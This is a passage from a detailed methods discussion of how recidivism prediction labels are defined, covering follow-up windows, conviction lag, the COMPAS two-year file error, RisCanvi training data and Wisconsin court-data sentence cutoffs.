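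State prisoners had new arrests far more often than people in the federal group. About 16% of the federal group were on probation, and 45% were in the lowest of the federal guidelines' six criminal history categories. A window length borrowed from one population may not capture the same share of reoffending in another. Singh and Castillo write that most recidivists in their setting reoffend within a year of release. In the 2005 state group, 53% of those with any arrest in nine years had one in the first year (44 out of 83). In the federal group, the equivalent share over eight years was 37%.

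First new arrests become less common over time, partly because fewer people remain who haven't had one, and partly because those who remain are less likely to be arrested. In the federal figures, police arrested 18.2% of the group in the first year. In the second, they arrested another 10.4% of the original group, or 12.7% of the people who had no new arrest so far. In the eighth year, they arrested about 3.4% of the people who had gone seven years without a new arrest.

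Many people labeled 0 after a short window are arrested later. With a two-year window, 71.4% of the federal group would have been labeled 0, and 29% of those people were arrested in the following six years. In the 2005 state group, 47% of the people with no arrest in the first three years were arrested in years four to nine. A 0 in these datasets therefore means only that no event had been recorded by the end of the window.

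The bureau also publishes the percentage of people arrested in each year after release. In the 2005 group, police arrested 24% of people during the ninth year. Most of them had already been arrested since their release, so they would already have had label 1. We can infer this because the share with any arrest rose by only four percentage points between years six and nine. The cumulative percentage is more useful for choosing a window, because a yes-or-no label changes only at the first event.

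Window length also affects comparisons between age groups. Cotter and colleagues found that, among people who were rearrested, the median time from release to arrest was 12 months for those under 21 at release, 20 months for those in their thirties and 22 months for those aged 50 or over. A one-year window would include half of the eventual arrestees under 21, but fewer than half of those in each older group. Shortening the window makes older people look safer relative to younger ones, and a model trained on the result may put too much weight on youth if its users care about the longer term.

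### What a longer window gains and costs

Cotter and colleagues write that following people for longer gives a more accurate estimate of recidivism or desistance (giving up crime). This is true for estimating how many people ever return, but less clearly so for a risk tool. A parole board that wants to know about the next two years gains little from a label that is the same for an arrest in month 3 and an arrest in month 90.

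A longer window produces more positive labels, which helps when the event is rare. In a small dataset, one year of follow-up may contain too few new violent offences to train a model, but five years may contain enough.

The main drawback of a longer window is that the data have to be older. To build a complete five-year label in December 2026, a researcher needs people who left prison by December 2021. A model trained on these data reflects how those people behaved, and how police and courts responded, under conditions that may no longer hold. CSG Justice Center estimates that the share of people returning to US state prisons within three years fell from about 35% to 28% over a decade. It lists several possible reasons, including changes in who goes to prison and in how parole officers treat technical violations. If officers stop sending people back for missed meetings, the base rate falls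 even if people commit just as many crimes.

The RisCanvi data contain a larger drop. Among people who left Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2014, 44% had label 1 after five years, compared with 29% of those who left in 2019. Singh and Castillo had to train their models mostly on the earlier group and test them on the later one, which had a much lower base rate. A shorter window would have let them train on more recent releases.

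An arrest can also mean different things early and late in the same follow-up window. The federal data include arrests for alleged violations of supervision, and courts had imposed supervision terms averaging 44 months. Among people with a supervision term and a new arrest, 76.3% had their first arrest before the term was due to end. In the first few years, many of these people could be arrested for conduct that is legal for people not under supervision, but by year seven most could not. Supervision therefore probably accounts for part of the steep early rise in rearrests.

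A long window also gives people more time to move away. About one in ten people who left state prisons in 2012 were arrested in a different state within five years. The bureau could see those arrests, but a dataset built from one state's courts would miss them, and would miss more with a longer window.

### The lag between offence and conviction

Labels based on convictions need a waiting period after the follow-up window closes, so that courts have time to deal with offences committed in its last months. Without this period, the labels miss many of those offences.

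A simple model of the problem assumes that offences are spread evenly over the window and that each conviction comes exactly six months after the offence. If the researcher stops collecting records when the window closes, a one-year window captures only half of the offences that will lead to conviction, a two-year window captures 75%, and a five-year window captures 90%. Real losses would usually be smaller because offences are more common early in the window.

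Statisticians at the UK's Ministry of Justice have traditionally added a waiting period to their proven reoffending statistics to allow for the delay between an offence and a conviction or caution. They look for offences committed within one year, then allow six more months for an outcome. An offence on the first day therefore has 18 months to reach an outcome, while one on the last day has six. The method still misses slow cases, which probably include a disproportionate share of serious or contested charges. If courts become slower, the measured reoffending rate can fall without any change in behaviour.

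This could have affected the newest RisCanvi labels. The five-year window for people released in 2019 closed during 2024, and a crime committed in its last months might not have led to a conviction until much later. If Singh and Castillo's records ended soon after the window, some of the drop from 44% to 29% could be due to cases still awaiting a verdict. The pandemic, early in the same window, is another possible cause.

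Arrests have little lag, but the Sentencing Commission preferred them because records often don't show how a case ended. In the records that Cotter and colleagues used, 44.1% of charges had no information about the outcome. Waiting longer won't recover an outcome that no court or agency ever reported. The missing outcomes also make the Commission's lower conviction rates hard to interpret. In the 2005 federal group, 49.3% of people had a new arrest within eight years and 31.7% had a new conviction, but some of those with a new arrest and no recorded conviction may have been convicted.

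### Pretrial windows

A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial usually asks whether the defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new offence while the case is open. A label that matches these questions has a window that opens when the defendant leaves jail and closes when the case ends, whether by dismissal, acquittal or sentence, so the window has no fixed length.

The length of this window depends on how long the court takes to resolve the case. Suppose two men each have a 2% chance of arrest in any month they spend on bail. One man's case ends after three months, so his chance of being labeled a pretrial failure (label 1) is about 6% (1 − 0.98³). The other man's case takes a year, so his chance is about 22% (1 − 0.98¹²). The second man is more than three times as likely to get label 1, even though their monthly risk is the same.

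A model trained on such labels can rate defendants as higher risk just because their cases take longer. If burglary cases take longer than shoplifting cases, a burglary charge will predict more arrests before trial even when the monthly risk of arrest is the same. Differences between counties can have the same effect, since defendants in a county with a backlog spend longer on bail.

Using the same number of months for everyone removes this distortion, but the label can then count arrests made after the case ends. Broward County uses COMPAS for release decisions, yet the score's two-year period can run long past that point. If a defendant's case closes after five months with a sentence of probation and police arrest him in month 20, his label is 1. Keeping him in jail until trial would not have physically prevented that offence, because he would have been free by then.

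The Maryland research has a similar mismatch. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues asked people whether it was fair for a model to rate two similar defendants differently. An example of the task defines "low-risk" as unlikely to be arrested for a violent crime "if released before trial". But the model was trained on a label that covered a full year from the arrest, however long the case lasted. Participants were therefore judging its ratings as predictions about the wrong period.

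## Keeping only people who could be followed for the whole window

The length of the follow-up window and the last day of the records determine whom a dataset can include. If the window is two years and the records end on 1 April 2016, the builder has to drop everyone whose window opened after 1 April 2014, including people who have already reoffended.

Dropping known reoffenders may seem like a waste of labels. Suppose 100 people answer a risk questionnaire on 1 October 2014, and 36 of them will face a new charge within two years. When the records end 18 months later, 30 of the 36 have been charged, so their labels are final. Of the other 70, six will be charged in the next six months and 64 won't, but the builder can't tell which are which.

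| What the builder does | People added to the dataset | Base rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all 100 and labels the 70 as 0 | 100 | 30% |
| Keeps the 30 and drops the 70 | 30 | 100% |
| Drops all 100 | 0 | – |

The true rate is 36%, so the first option understates reoffending slightly and the second overstates it greatly. The second does so because a builder can confirm a 1 as soon as the new event occurs, but can confirm a 0 only when the window closes. Any rule that includes people once their label is certain therefore includes recent reoffenders and excludes recent non-reoffenders. Whether someone is in the dataset should depend on their start date, not on what they did afterwards.

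If N people have complete windows and R of them have label 1, the base rate is R/N. Mistakenly adding k recent reoffenders changes it to (R + k)/(N + k), which is higher unless everyone already had label 1.

### The error in the two-year COMPAS file

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that ProPublica had followed many of the 7,214 people in its file for less than two years, though ProPublica said it had followed all of them for two years.

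Before applying the two-year rule, ProPublica had 10,331 usable cases: 3,473 people who had reoffended at some point and 6,858 who hadn't. Afterwards, it had 3,471 reoffenders and 3,743 non-reoffenders. The rule removed 3,115 non-reoffenders, and ProPublica dropped two reoffenders only because they had no COMPAS score category.

Barenstein traces the error to ProPublica keeping people who had either been followed for two years or reoffended within two years. It is unclear whether this was a slip in the code or a mistaken idea of what the rule should be. Either way, all 998 people in the file who were screened after 1 April 2014 are reoffenders.

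Without those 998, the file has 6,216 people, of whom 2,253 reoffended within two years. The base rate falls from 45.1% (3,251 of 7,214) to 36.2%. ProPublica's file had 44% more two-year reoffenders than it should have.

The files for violent recidivism have the same fault. Barenstein also found that ProPublica had dropped people whose new offence was non-violent from the smaller file, when they should have been labelled 0. This probably affects the 16% violent base rate (652 of 4,020) given earlier. That sample has 3,368 people with label 0, almost the same as the 3,363 in the general sample of 6,172, so the non-violent reoffenders can't be among them. Dividing the 652 by 6,172 instead gives about 11%, before any correction for screening dates.

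### Which measures the correction changes

The table shows the COMPAS results with and without the 998 people, again counting medium and high scores as "high risk".

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, label 1 | 2,035 | 1,412 |
| High risk, label 0 | 1,282 | 1,282 |
| Low risk, label 1 | 1,216 | 841 |
| Low risk, label 0 | 2,681 | 2,681 |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
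| Positive predictive value | 61% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Share of predictions that match the label | 65.4% | 65.8% |

The false positive rate can't change, because the correction removes only people with label 1.

The false negative rate held steady because the 998 had much the same scores as the other reoffenders. COMPAS rated 62% of them medium or high, against 63% of the rest. The 998 were relatively fast reoffenders, since someone screened in December 2014 had to reoffend within about 16 months to get into the file. If COMPAS had been better at identifying fast reoffenders than slow ones, the error would have lowered the false negative rate and made COMPAS look more sensitive than it was.

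The positive predictive value falls because the correction takes 623 people out of the correct flags and nobody out of the incorrect ones. In terms of odds, the relationship is:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − false negative rate) / false positive rate]

The second bracket, which describes how well the score separates the two groups, is about 1.94 in both files. The first bracket falls from 0.82 to 0.57, so the product falls from 1.59 to 1.10 and the positive predictive value falls from 61% to 52%. In the corrected file, nearly half of the people with a medium or high score had no new charge within two years.

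The same relationship underlies the long argument over whether COMPAS is fair. *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a 2016 paper, uses it to show that if two groups have different base rates and a score has the same positive predictive value in both, its false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal across the groups.

ProPublica's best-known finding was that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score. The correction does not change these rates, which are 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The false negative rate stays at 28% for Black defendants and rises from 48% to 49% for white defendants.

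Northpointe had replied that a high score meant about the same thing for both groups. The corrected file supports that reply slightly less well. The positive predictive values fall from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, which widens the gap from four points to six. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had left out overall accuracy, which was similar for the two groups. In the corrected file, it is 62% for Black defendants and 69% for white defendants. The gaps grow because the late additions made up a third of the white reoffenders but only 29% of the Black ones. Northpointe used ProPublica's data for its reply and, as Barenstein points out, missed the error too.

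A smaller asymmetry remains in the corrected file. ProPublica required two years out of custody for non-reoffenders but not for reoffenders, so it dropped some non-reoffenders who were screened before April 2014 and then served a sentence. About 71% of non-reoffenders screened on 1 April 2014 had spent two years out of custody by the end of the records, compared with 88% of those screened in mid-January. When Barenstein moved the cutoff back to 15 January, the base rate hardly changed (36.3%).

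But an earlier cutoff doesn't restore the people ProPublica had already dropped. Roughly one in ten non-reoffenders from before January 2014 is also missing. Restoring them would lower the base rate to about 34%. Barenstein got the same figure by running a survival analysis, which can use people with incomplete follow-up, on all 10,331 cases.

### Models trained on the uncorrected file

The error did not affect COMPAS's false positive rate, because the scores already existed when ProPublica built the file, but it can affect new models trained on the file. If the extra reoffenders resemble the others, a logistic regression (a standard model for predicting yes-or-no outcomes) will overstate everyone's odds of reoffending by a factor of about 1.44. Someone whose real risk is 41% gets a prediction of 50%, the usual threshold for a flag. The model therefore flags more people, including more who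 would not have reoffended.

Including a date among the predictors would do more damage, because the model could learn that anyone booked into jail after April 2014 reoffends. That rule is perfectly accurate in this file but wouldn't make sense in other data. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, call this data leakage and warn that ProPublica's standard filters don't remove it. They found 81 articles on algorithmic fairness that used the COMPAS data.

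Researchers often don't say exactly what they did, so it's hard to tell how many of those articles used corrected data. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, looked at 69 publications that used COMPAS and found several versions of the dataset in use. They couldn't work out what the model was predicting in 41 of 262 experiments across all the fairness datasets they studied. For their own comparison of how researchers handle race in the COMPAS data, they used ProPublica's uncorrected two-year file.

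Recent papers suggest that the uncorrected file is still in common use:

- *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) and *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) each use 5,278 Black and white defendants. This is exactly the number in ProPublica's uncorrected sample after its other filters (3,175 plus 2,103).
- *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) gives a base rate of 47% for Black and white defendants. In the corrected file it would be about 38%.
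- *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) names the two-year file as its source.
- *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) lists the filters it takes from ProPublica, and a cutoff for screening dates isn't among them.

*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) is an exception. It studies the time until reoffending in about 10,000 defendants, so it doesn't need the two-year file. These papers are too small a sample of a large literature to support a percentage. Still, a one-line correction had been public for six years when the earliest of them appeared.

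The error may not matter much if a paper only shows that a new fairness method runs. It matters more if the paper reports predicted risks, positive predictive values or the share of people flagged, since these all depend on the base rate.

### The RisCanvi training set

Singh and Castillo treated only the releases from 2010 to 2014 as complete for training. From the 2015 to 2018 releases, they deliberately kept only the people who had already reoffended.

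| Release years | Use | People | Share with label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | Training | 8,177 | 44% |
| 2015–2018 | Training | 1,958 | 100% |
| 2019 | Test | 1,881 | 29% |

About 3,600 of the first group had label 1. With the 1,958 added, the training set has roughly 5,560 reoffenders among 10,135 people, a base rate of about 55%, which is nearly twice the rate in the test set.

Some of the people left out did reoffend. The full dataset has 17,542 releases and a reoffending rate of 39%, which implies that around 35% of those released from 2015 to 2018 eventually reoffended. If everyone had complete labels, the base rate for 2010 to 2018 would have been about 40%.

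Unlike ProPublica, Singh and Castillo confined the asymmetry to the training data. Their test set includes everyone released in 2019, whatever they did next, so the test results measure how the models perform on a normal group of released people.

The study compared four models. The first is RisCanvi as the prison service now uses it. The second, CatBoost, combines many decision trees. The third, SLIM, is a scoring system that adds up whole-number points. The fourth, FairSLIM-LRP, uses 78 scoring systems with similar accuracy and small differences in error rates between groups, and it flags a person only if all 78 do.

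| Model | False positive rate, training | False positive rate, test | False negative rate, training | False negative rate, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 2.9% | 5.2% | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| CatBoost | 26.2% | 46.6% | 17.7% | 12.1% |
| SLIM | 26.1% | 43.0% | 22.4% | 17.0% |
| FairSLIM-LRP | 14.5% | 27.8% | 38.4% | 31.1% |

RisCanvi's training figures cover only 2010 to 2014. The three new models are clearly better at finding reoffenders. In the test, they score 70% to 71% on balanced accuracy, compared with 55% for RisCanvi. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly.

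But the models also flag far more non-reoffenders in the test than in training. False positives rose and false negatives fell, so the models were flagging more reoffenders and more non-reoffenders. Fitting the training data too closely should, alone, have raised both kinds of error.

The 55% base rate can't be the whole explanation, because Singh and Castillo trained SLIM with an objective that gives reoffenders and non-reoffenders equal total weight. That cancels the simple effect of having too many reoffenders. A likelier cause is the same kind of leakage as in the COMPAS file. Every training case from 2015 to 2018 is a reoffender, so anything that changed in the evaluations over the years, such as how staff fill in a particular item, becomes a sign of reoffending. People released in 2019 would show that sign as well. The prison population may also have changed, which would help explain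 why RisCanvi's false positive rate rose too, even though it wasn't trained on this split.

Some evidence suggests that the added reoffenders were unusual. RisCanvi's accuracy is 60.8% on the 2010–2014 releases and 49.7% once the 1,958 are included. This implies that it correctly predicted reoffending for about 65 of the 1,958, or 3%, compared with 15% of the earlier reoffenders and 16% of those released in 2019. RisCanvi rated the added group as much lower risk than other reoffenders, whereas the late additions to the COMPAS file had ordinary scores. The reason for the low ratings is unclear.

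Singh and Castillo give two reasons for their choice. One is that any training set assembled for real use will lack confirmed non-reoffenders from recent years. This is true, but it doesn't explain why they kept the recent reoffenders, since a builder can drop both groups. They also suggest that the missing non-reoffenders help explain why FairSLIM-LRP works well. It leans towards low risk, and most of the missing people would not have reoffended.

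Their other reason is that two alternatives gave consistently lower accuracy in preliminary experiments: training on the complete years alone, and sampling from the incomplete years by probability. This is a reasonable argument, because the purpose of a training set is to produce good predictions, and 1,958 recent cases may be worth some distortion. But they omitted the results "for brevity", so readers can't see how large the difference was, or whether the gain came from catching more reoffenders while also raising more false alarms. It's also unclear whether "accuracy" means balanced accuracy. This matters because on plain accuracy, CatBoost and SLIM score 64% and 65% in the test, below the 71% that a model would score by flagging nobody.

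The missing comparison matters a good deal for a parole decision because it would show how many of SLIM's false positives come from the way the training set was put together. Those false positives made up 43% of the people who stayed out of trouble.

### Plotting cases by start date

Barenstein found the COMPAS error with a simple plot that anyone can make from a file with start dates. It shows how many windows opened each week, with one chart for people labeled 1 and another for people labeled 0. The charts may differ in height, but they should cover the same dates. In ProPublica's file, the 0s stop at the start of April 2014, while the 1s continue until December.

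A table of base rates by quarter does the same job:

| Quarter of screening | Share with label 1 |
|---|---|
| January–March 2013 | 38.4% |
| April–June 2013 | 35.4% |
| July–September 2013 | 35.5% |
| October–December 2013 | 35.3% |
| January–March 2014 | 35.2% |
| April–June 2014 | 99.1% |
| July–September 2014 | 100% |
| October–December 2014 | 100% |

The April–June 2014 figure is just under 100% because ProPublica kept non-reoffenders screened on 1 April. In the RisCanvi training set, cases labelled 0 would stop at the end of 2014, while cases labelled 1 would continue to 2018.

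The number of people screened in Broward County dropped sharply in June and July 2013, for reasons Barenstein couldn't determine. The drop appears for both label values and in the raw scores from the sheriff's office, so ProPublica's labelling didn't cause it.

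## Sentence-length cutoffs and extended follow-up

A person can spend most of a complete follow-up window in custody. If a judge sentences a man to 22 months in custody and he serves all of it, a two-year window from judgment includes only two months in which police could arrest him on the street. Prisoners can also commit crimes, but prison staff may deal with the offence without a new court case.

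To correct for this, a builder needs to know when each person left custody, which court files usually don't show. *Access to the public records of the Wisconsin circuit courts* explains that Wisconsin Circuit Court Access, the state's public court website, displays an exact copy of what court staff in each county entered into the case management system. Those staff know what sentence the judge imposed, but the jail or prison decides the release date later.

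The time a person serves can differ a lot from the sentence imposed. Under a Wisconsin statute reproduced by Justia, a legal publisher, people in county jails can earn a day off their sentence for every three days of community service work, in addition to other time off for good behaviour. Courts also normally credit time spent in jail before trial toward the sentence. Someone released under supervision can return to prison for breaking the conditions, which increases the time served.

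Ash and colleagues write that no comparable source has the exact jail record of every defendant in Wisconsin. J-PAL's guide for researchers, *Wisconsin Department of Corrections Data*, does describe a monthly file on every individual in the department's care. With enough of these files, a researcher could date most prison releases to within a month. But the department runs the state prisons, and short sentences are usually served in county jails, so WCLD would still have lacked release dates for many people.

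### The two Wisconsin labels

Ash and colleagues considered two simple solutions and found problems with both. One was to set the label to missing for everyone with a custodial sentence, but that would have discarded a lot of useful data. Li and colleagues illustrate this in their earlier paper with three defendants who stay in jail for 12, 22 and 24 months after judgment. With a two-year window, the first still has a year in which to reoffend, the second has two months and the third has none. Setting all three labels to missing would discard useful data about the first.

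The other solution was to follow each person until two years after the end of their sentence. This would give everyone two years at liberty if they all served exactly the sentence imposed, but many serve more or less.

Finding no consensus in the literature, they released two labels, each a compromise:

- The 180-day label is 1 if the defendant has a new case within two years of judgment and 0 otherwise. It is missing if the sentence is longer than 180 days.
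- The extended label uses a follow-up window of two years plus the length of the sentence, also counted from judgment. It is missing if the sentence is longer than two years.

The 180-day label is the default in WCLD. It is also the only version available for violent recidivism, so anyone using the dataset to study that outcome has to accept the cutoff or build a new label from the court records.

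They argue that a 180-day cutoff keeps most of the data and leaves enough of the window for a defendant to "reveal crime potential". This supports a cutoff somewhere well below two years, but it doesn't favour 180 days over 120 or 270. They don't report results for other values.

The two labels differ in both the cutoff and the length of the window. Li and colleagues explain that with a two-year cutoff and an unchanged window, someone could spend nearly the whole window in jail and still get a 0. They therefore added the length of the jail sentence to the window "for every defendant", including people with short sentences, who already had a 180-day label. A researcher who gets different results with the two labels can't immediately tell which change caused the difference. Restricting both labels to people with sentences of 180 days or less would isolate the effect of the longer window.

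### Five invented defendants

Suppose a Wisconsin court sentences five people on the same day. The table counts months from that day.

| Sentence and later events | 180-day label | Extended window | Extended label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation; new case in month 20 | 1 | 24 months | 1 |
| 150 days; new case in month 26 | 0 | 29 months | 1 |
| 300 days; no new case | Missing | 34 months | 0 |
| 18 months, released after 9; new case in month 40 | Missing | 42 months | 1 |
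| Three years; any later events | Missing | – | Missing |

The labels are the same for the probationer, whose window is the same under both rules, and for the person with the three-year sentence, which exceeds both cutoffs. They differ for the other three people.

Of the five people, only the woman with the 150-day sentence has a definite label under both rules and a different one under each. Her new case came two months after the ordinary window closed but three months before the extended one did. If she served all 150 days, she had been free for about 21 months by then, and the extended label seems fairer to compare with the probationer's. If she got out after 50 days, she had been free for more than 24 months, and the ordinary label of 0 seems fairer. The court file doesn't show which happened.

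The man with the 300-day sentence gets no label under the 180-day rule, even though he was free for more than a year before the two years ended. Under the extended rule he gets a label of 0, which is reasonable if he served most of his sentence.

The man with the 18-month sentence is the most awkward case. He left custody after nine months and went 31 months without a new case. For the probationer, a new case in month 31 would have fallen outside the window, and the label would be 0. Because of his early release, this man was labeled 1 for reoffending after a longer time at liberty.

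His label also depends on the length of the sentence the judge imposed, which had no effect on how long he spent in custody. If the judge had imposed nine months and he had served all nine, his window would have been 33 months. The new case in month 40 would then have fallen outside the window, and his extended label would have been 0.

### Time at liberty under each rule

Simple formulas show what each rule gets wrong. Let S be the sentence imposed and T the time served after judgment, both in days. If nothing else puts the person in custody, the time at liberty within the window is:

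180-day label: 730 − T

Extended label: 730 + S − T

Under the 180-day label, the longer people stay in custody, up to the cutoff, the less time at liberty they have during follow-up. Someone who serves all 180 days is at liberty for 550 of the 730 days, or about 75%. Under the extended label, everyone has exactly 730 days at liberty if S and T are equal. If they differ, the time at liberty is off by the difference between them.

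| Sentence imposed | Time served | Days at liberty, 180-day label | Days at liberty, extended label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | None | 730 | 730 |
| 150 days | 150 days | 580 | 730 |
| 150 days | 75 days | 655 | 805 |
| 180 days | 180 days | 550 | 730 |
| 300 days | 300 days | Missing | 730 |
| 18 months | 9 months | Missing | About 1,004 |

Suppose everyone has the same 2% chance of a new case in each month at liberty. A probationer then has a 38% chance of label 1 under either rule. Someone who serves all of a 180-day sentence has a 31% chance under the 180-day rule, so jail time makes this person look safer than the probationer. The man who served nine months of an 18-month sentence has a 49% chance under the extended rule, so he looks more dangerous than the probationer.

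Real differences are probably smaller, because new offences are most common soon after release and both rules change the end of the window. The 180-day label leaves out later months at liberty, and the extended label adds even later ones.

### What the 180-day cutoff removes

The cutoff mostly removes people whom judges considered serious offenders. According to Justia's *2023 Wisconsin Statutes & Annotations* (2023), when a statute doesn't specify where a sentence is served, people normally serve sentences of less than a year in a county jail and sentences of more than a year in a state prison. They can serve a one-year sentence in either. If WCLD's sentence lengths include prison terms, nobody whom a judge sent to state prison in the index case has a 180-day label.

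Some of the people removed committed lesser offences. WisLawHelp, a legal information website, lists battery and theft under $2,500 as Class A misdemeanours, which carry up to nine months in jail. A person sentenced to eight months for battery is over the cutoff. Class A misdemeanours are the most severe charge in 31% of WCLD's cases, though most of these defendants presumably get much less than the maximum.

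Felonies make up 32% of the cases in the dataset, and 8% of all cases are missing a 180-day label. Even if every missing case were a felony, three quarters of the felony cases would still have a label. The defendants in those labeled cases got probation, a short sentence or some other penalty.

This makes the remaining felony cases unrepresentative. Suppose judges sentence 100 people for burglary and send 30 to prison, mostly those with long records and no job or family to return to. The other 70 stay in the data. A model trained on them estimates how often burglars reoffend when a judge has decided that a light sentence was enough. This problem is called selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes appear in the data.

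The problem is especially relevant to the use Li and colleagues have in mind. They start the window at judgment because they assume a judge will consult the score at sentencing. The judge hasn't yet chosen a sentence at that point, so the tool must score everyone, including people who will go to prison. But its training data leave out people whom earlier judges sent to prison. The model may be least reliable for people on the borderline between probation and prison, where the judge has most reason to want advice.

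A sharp cutoff also makes small recording decisions important. Judges tend to choose round numbers, such as six months. A six-month sentence is 180 days and keeps its label if the builder counts every month as 30 days, but it is usually 181 to 184 days and loses its label if the builder counts calendar days. Ash and colleagues describe the sentence field as a number of days but don't explain how they converted months. Anyone with the file could count the sentences between 175 and 185 days to see whether this affects many people.

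### What the extension adds

Extending the window recovers some of the more serious cases, but it also makes the definition of reoffending depend on the judge. Among people with an extended label, someone sentenced to probation has to stay out of the court records for two years to get a 0, while someone sentenced to two years in custody has to stay out of them for four, including the time in custody. Ash and colleagues acknowledge that using the judge's sentence "creates even more bias" in the label.

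The distortion depends on how early people leave custody. If everyone served their full sentence, a harsh judge would lengthen the follow-up window and the time in custody by the same amount, and the label would allow a fair comparison. If everyone served half, each extra month of sentence would add half a month outside custody, giving people with longer sentences more time to be caught.

People who get out early may also be those who behave well in custody or do community service work. If so, the extended rule gives the most extra exposure to people who are less likely to reoffend, which makes them look riskier than they are.

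Unequal sentencing can affect the label. Ash and Marangon found that Wisconsin judges incarcerate Black defendants more often than similar white defendants. If both groups serve the same fraction of their sentences before early release, the group with longer sentences spends more time at liberty during the extended window. This raises its base rate even if its monthly risk is the same.

A model trained on the extended label can also learn the effect of the follow-up window as if it were risk. If sentence length is a predictor, the model can associate longer sentences with more 1s partly because they come with longer windows. The models that Ash and colleagues trained didn't use sentence length, but they did use the type of offence and the number of earlier cases. Judges base sentences on both, so these models could still have learned some of the same pattern.

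### Missing labels by race

The rules remove different shares of different groups. Ash and colleagues report the following missing shares:

| Group | 180-day label | Extended label |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 8.07% | 4.71% |
| White | 6.67% | 3.67% |
| Black | 12.86% | 8.24% |
| Hispanic | 6.53% | 3.65% |
| Native American | 6.86% | 3.74% |
| Asian | 7.67% | 5.13% |

About 119,000 cases have no 180-day label and about 70,000 have no extended label, so the extended rule labels roughly 50,000 more cases.

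Black defendants account for 23% of all cases but 36% of those without a 180-day label. The extended rule narrows the gap between Black and white defendants in the share of cases without a label from 6.2 percentage points to 4.6, but it widens the gap in relative terms. A Black defendant's case is 1.9 times as likely as a white defendant's to have no 180-day label and 2.2 times as likely to have no extended label. The ratio is higher under the extended rule because the difference between the groups is larger among sentences over two years.

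Li and colleagues suggest that Black defendants may tend to receive longer sentences. This seems the obvious explanation for the gap in missing labels, since sentence length determines whether a label is missing. Part of the gap comes from the charges, as about 40% of Black defendants' cases are felonies, compared with 31% of white defendants' cases. But the charges don't explain all of it. Even if every missing 180-day label belonged to a felony case, labels would be missing for 32% of Black defendants' felonies and 22% of white defendants' felonies.

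More serious felonies or longer criminal records could account for some of the remaining difference, so these figures alone don't show that judges treated similar people differently. But the 180-day label leaves out a larger share of Black defendants' cases, since its base rates cover 87% of their cases and 93% of white defendants' cases.

Researchers who compare error rates between racial groups should therefore state which label they used. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) used WCLD to test a model that can decline to predict when it is uncertain or when the prediction looks unfair, and compared its errors for white, Black and other defendants. They don't name the label in the main text, where they describe the task as predicting who will not reoffend and refer readers to their code for the preprocessing. The choice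 of label affects which defendants are in the comparison, even before the model declines to predict for any of them.

### Reoffenders above the cutoff

The description of the 180-day label leaves unclear whether people above the cutoff who re-offend are also treated as missing. Ash and colleagues write that they treat the outcomes of people above the cutoff as missing "even if they do not re-offend within the follow-up period". One would expect "even if they do", since a new case within two years is observed however long the sentence was.

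Suppose a judge sentences a woman to 300 days and she has a new case in month 20. There are two ways to read the rule:

| Reading | Her 180-day label | Label with the same sentence and no new case |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone above the cutoff is missing | Missing | Missing |
| Only people without a new case are missing | 1 | Missing |

Under the narrower reading, the dataset would repeat the kind of error that Barenstein found in the COMPAS file. A sentence above the cutoff would also predict reoffending perfectly, because every labelled person with such a sentence would have a label of 1.

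The wording mostly supports the broader reading, in which everyone above the cutoff is missing a label. In the datasheet, Ash and colleagues write that the label is missing for some defendants "depending on their sentence", without mentioning what those defendants did afterwards. Li and colleagues add that people above the cutoff are "dropped from the dataset". This can't be true of the full file, since both papers report the same 1,476,967 cases. Li and colleagues may mean that they dropped these people before training their models.

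The published totals are another way to test the two readings. Under the 180-day rule, 42.21% of labelled cases have label 1, which works out to about 573,000 cases. Under the extended rule, the share is 41.68%, or about 587,000 cases. The extended rule therefore labels 49,600 more cases but adds only some 13,500 with label 1.

A longer follow-up window can change a label from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. If everyone above the 180-day cutoff was missing before, at most 13,500 (27%) of the 49,600 newly labelled people have a 1. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 13,500 will be people like the woman with the 150-day sentence, who already had a label.

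That rate is strikingly low. People with sentences between 180 days and two years have follow-up windows of two and a half to four years, yet they have a new case much less often than people with short sentences or none, 42% of whom have one within two years. This may be because some served longer than their sentences or were older when they got out, or because others broke the law while under supervision and went back to prison without a new court case.

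Under the narrower reading, the newly labelled people would be those who had no new case in the first two years, and at most 27% of them would have had one during the extension. That is also plausible, so we can't tell from the totals which reading is correct.

The file contains both the label and the sentence for each case, so a user can check which reading is correct by counting how many cases with sentences over 180 days have a 180-day label of 1. If many do, the narrower reading is correct, and the user should set the 180-day label to missing for all cases with sentences that long before doing anything else.

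### Jail days and prison terms

Both rules depend on sentence length, and the description of that field is also unclear. Ash and colleagues calculated it from "assigned days of jail". If a case had several charges on the same date, they took the longest jail sentence. If there was no jail sentence, they used days in a house of correction, a type of local institution, but they don't mention state prison.

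If this is read literally, the labels would be nearly useless for serious offenders. A man sentenced to five years in prison and no jail term would have a sentence length of zero. He would pass both cutoffs and get a two-year window starting at judgment. He would spend that whole window in prison, so his label would almost certainly be 0.

The field almost certainly includes prison terms, at least in most cases, and "jail" is probably a loose term for any incarceration. Sentences of more than a year normally go to state prison, so a field that held only jail terms would almost never exceed two years. Yet 4.71% of cases have no extended label. Some house of correction terms may be that long, but they are unlikely to account for 70,000 cases.

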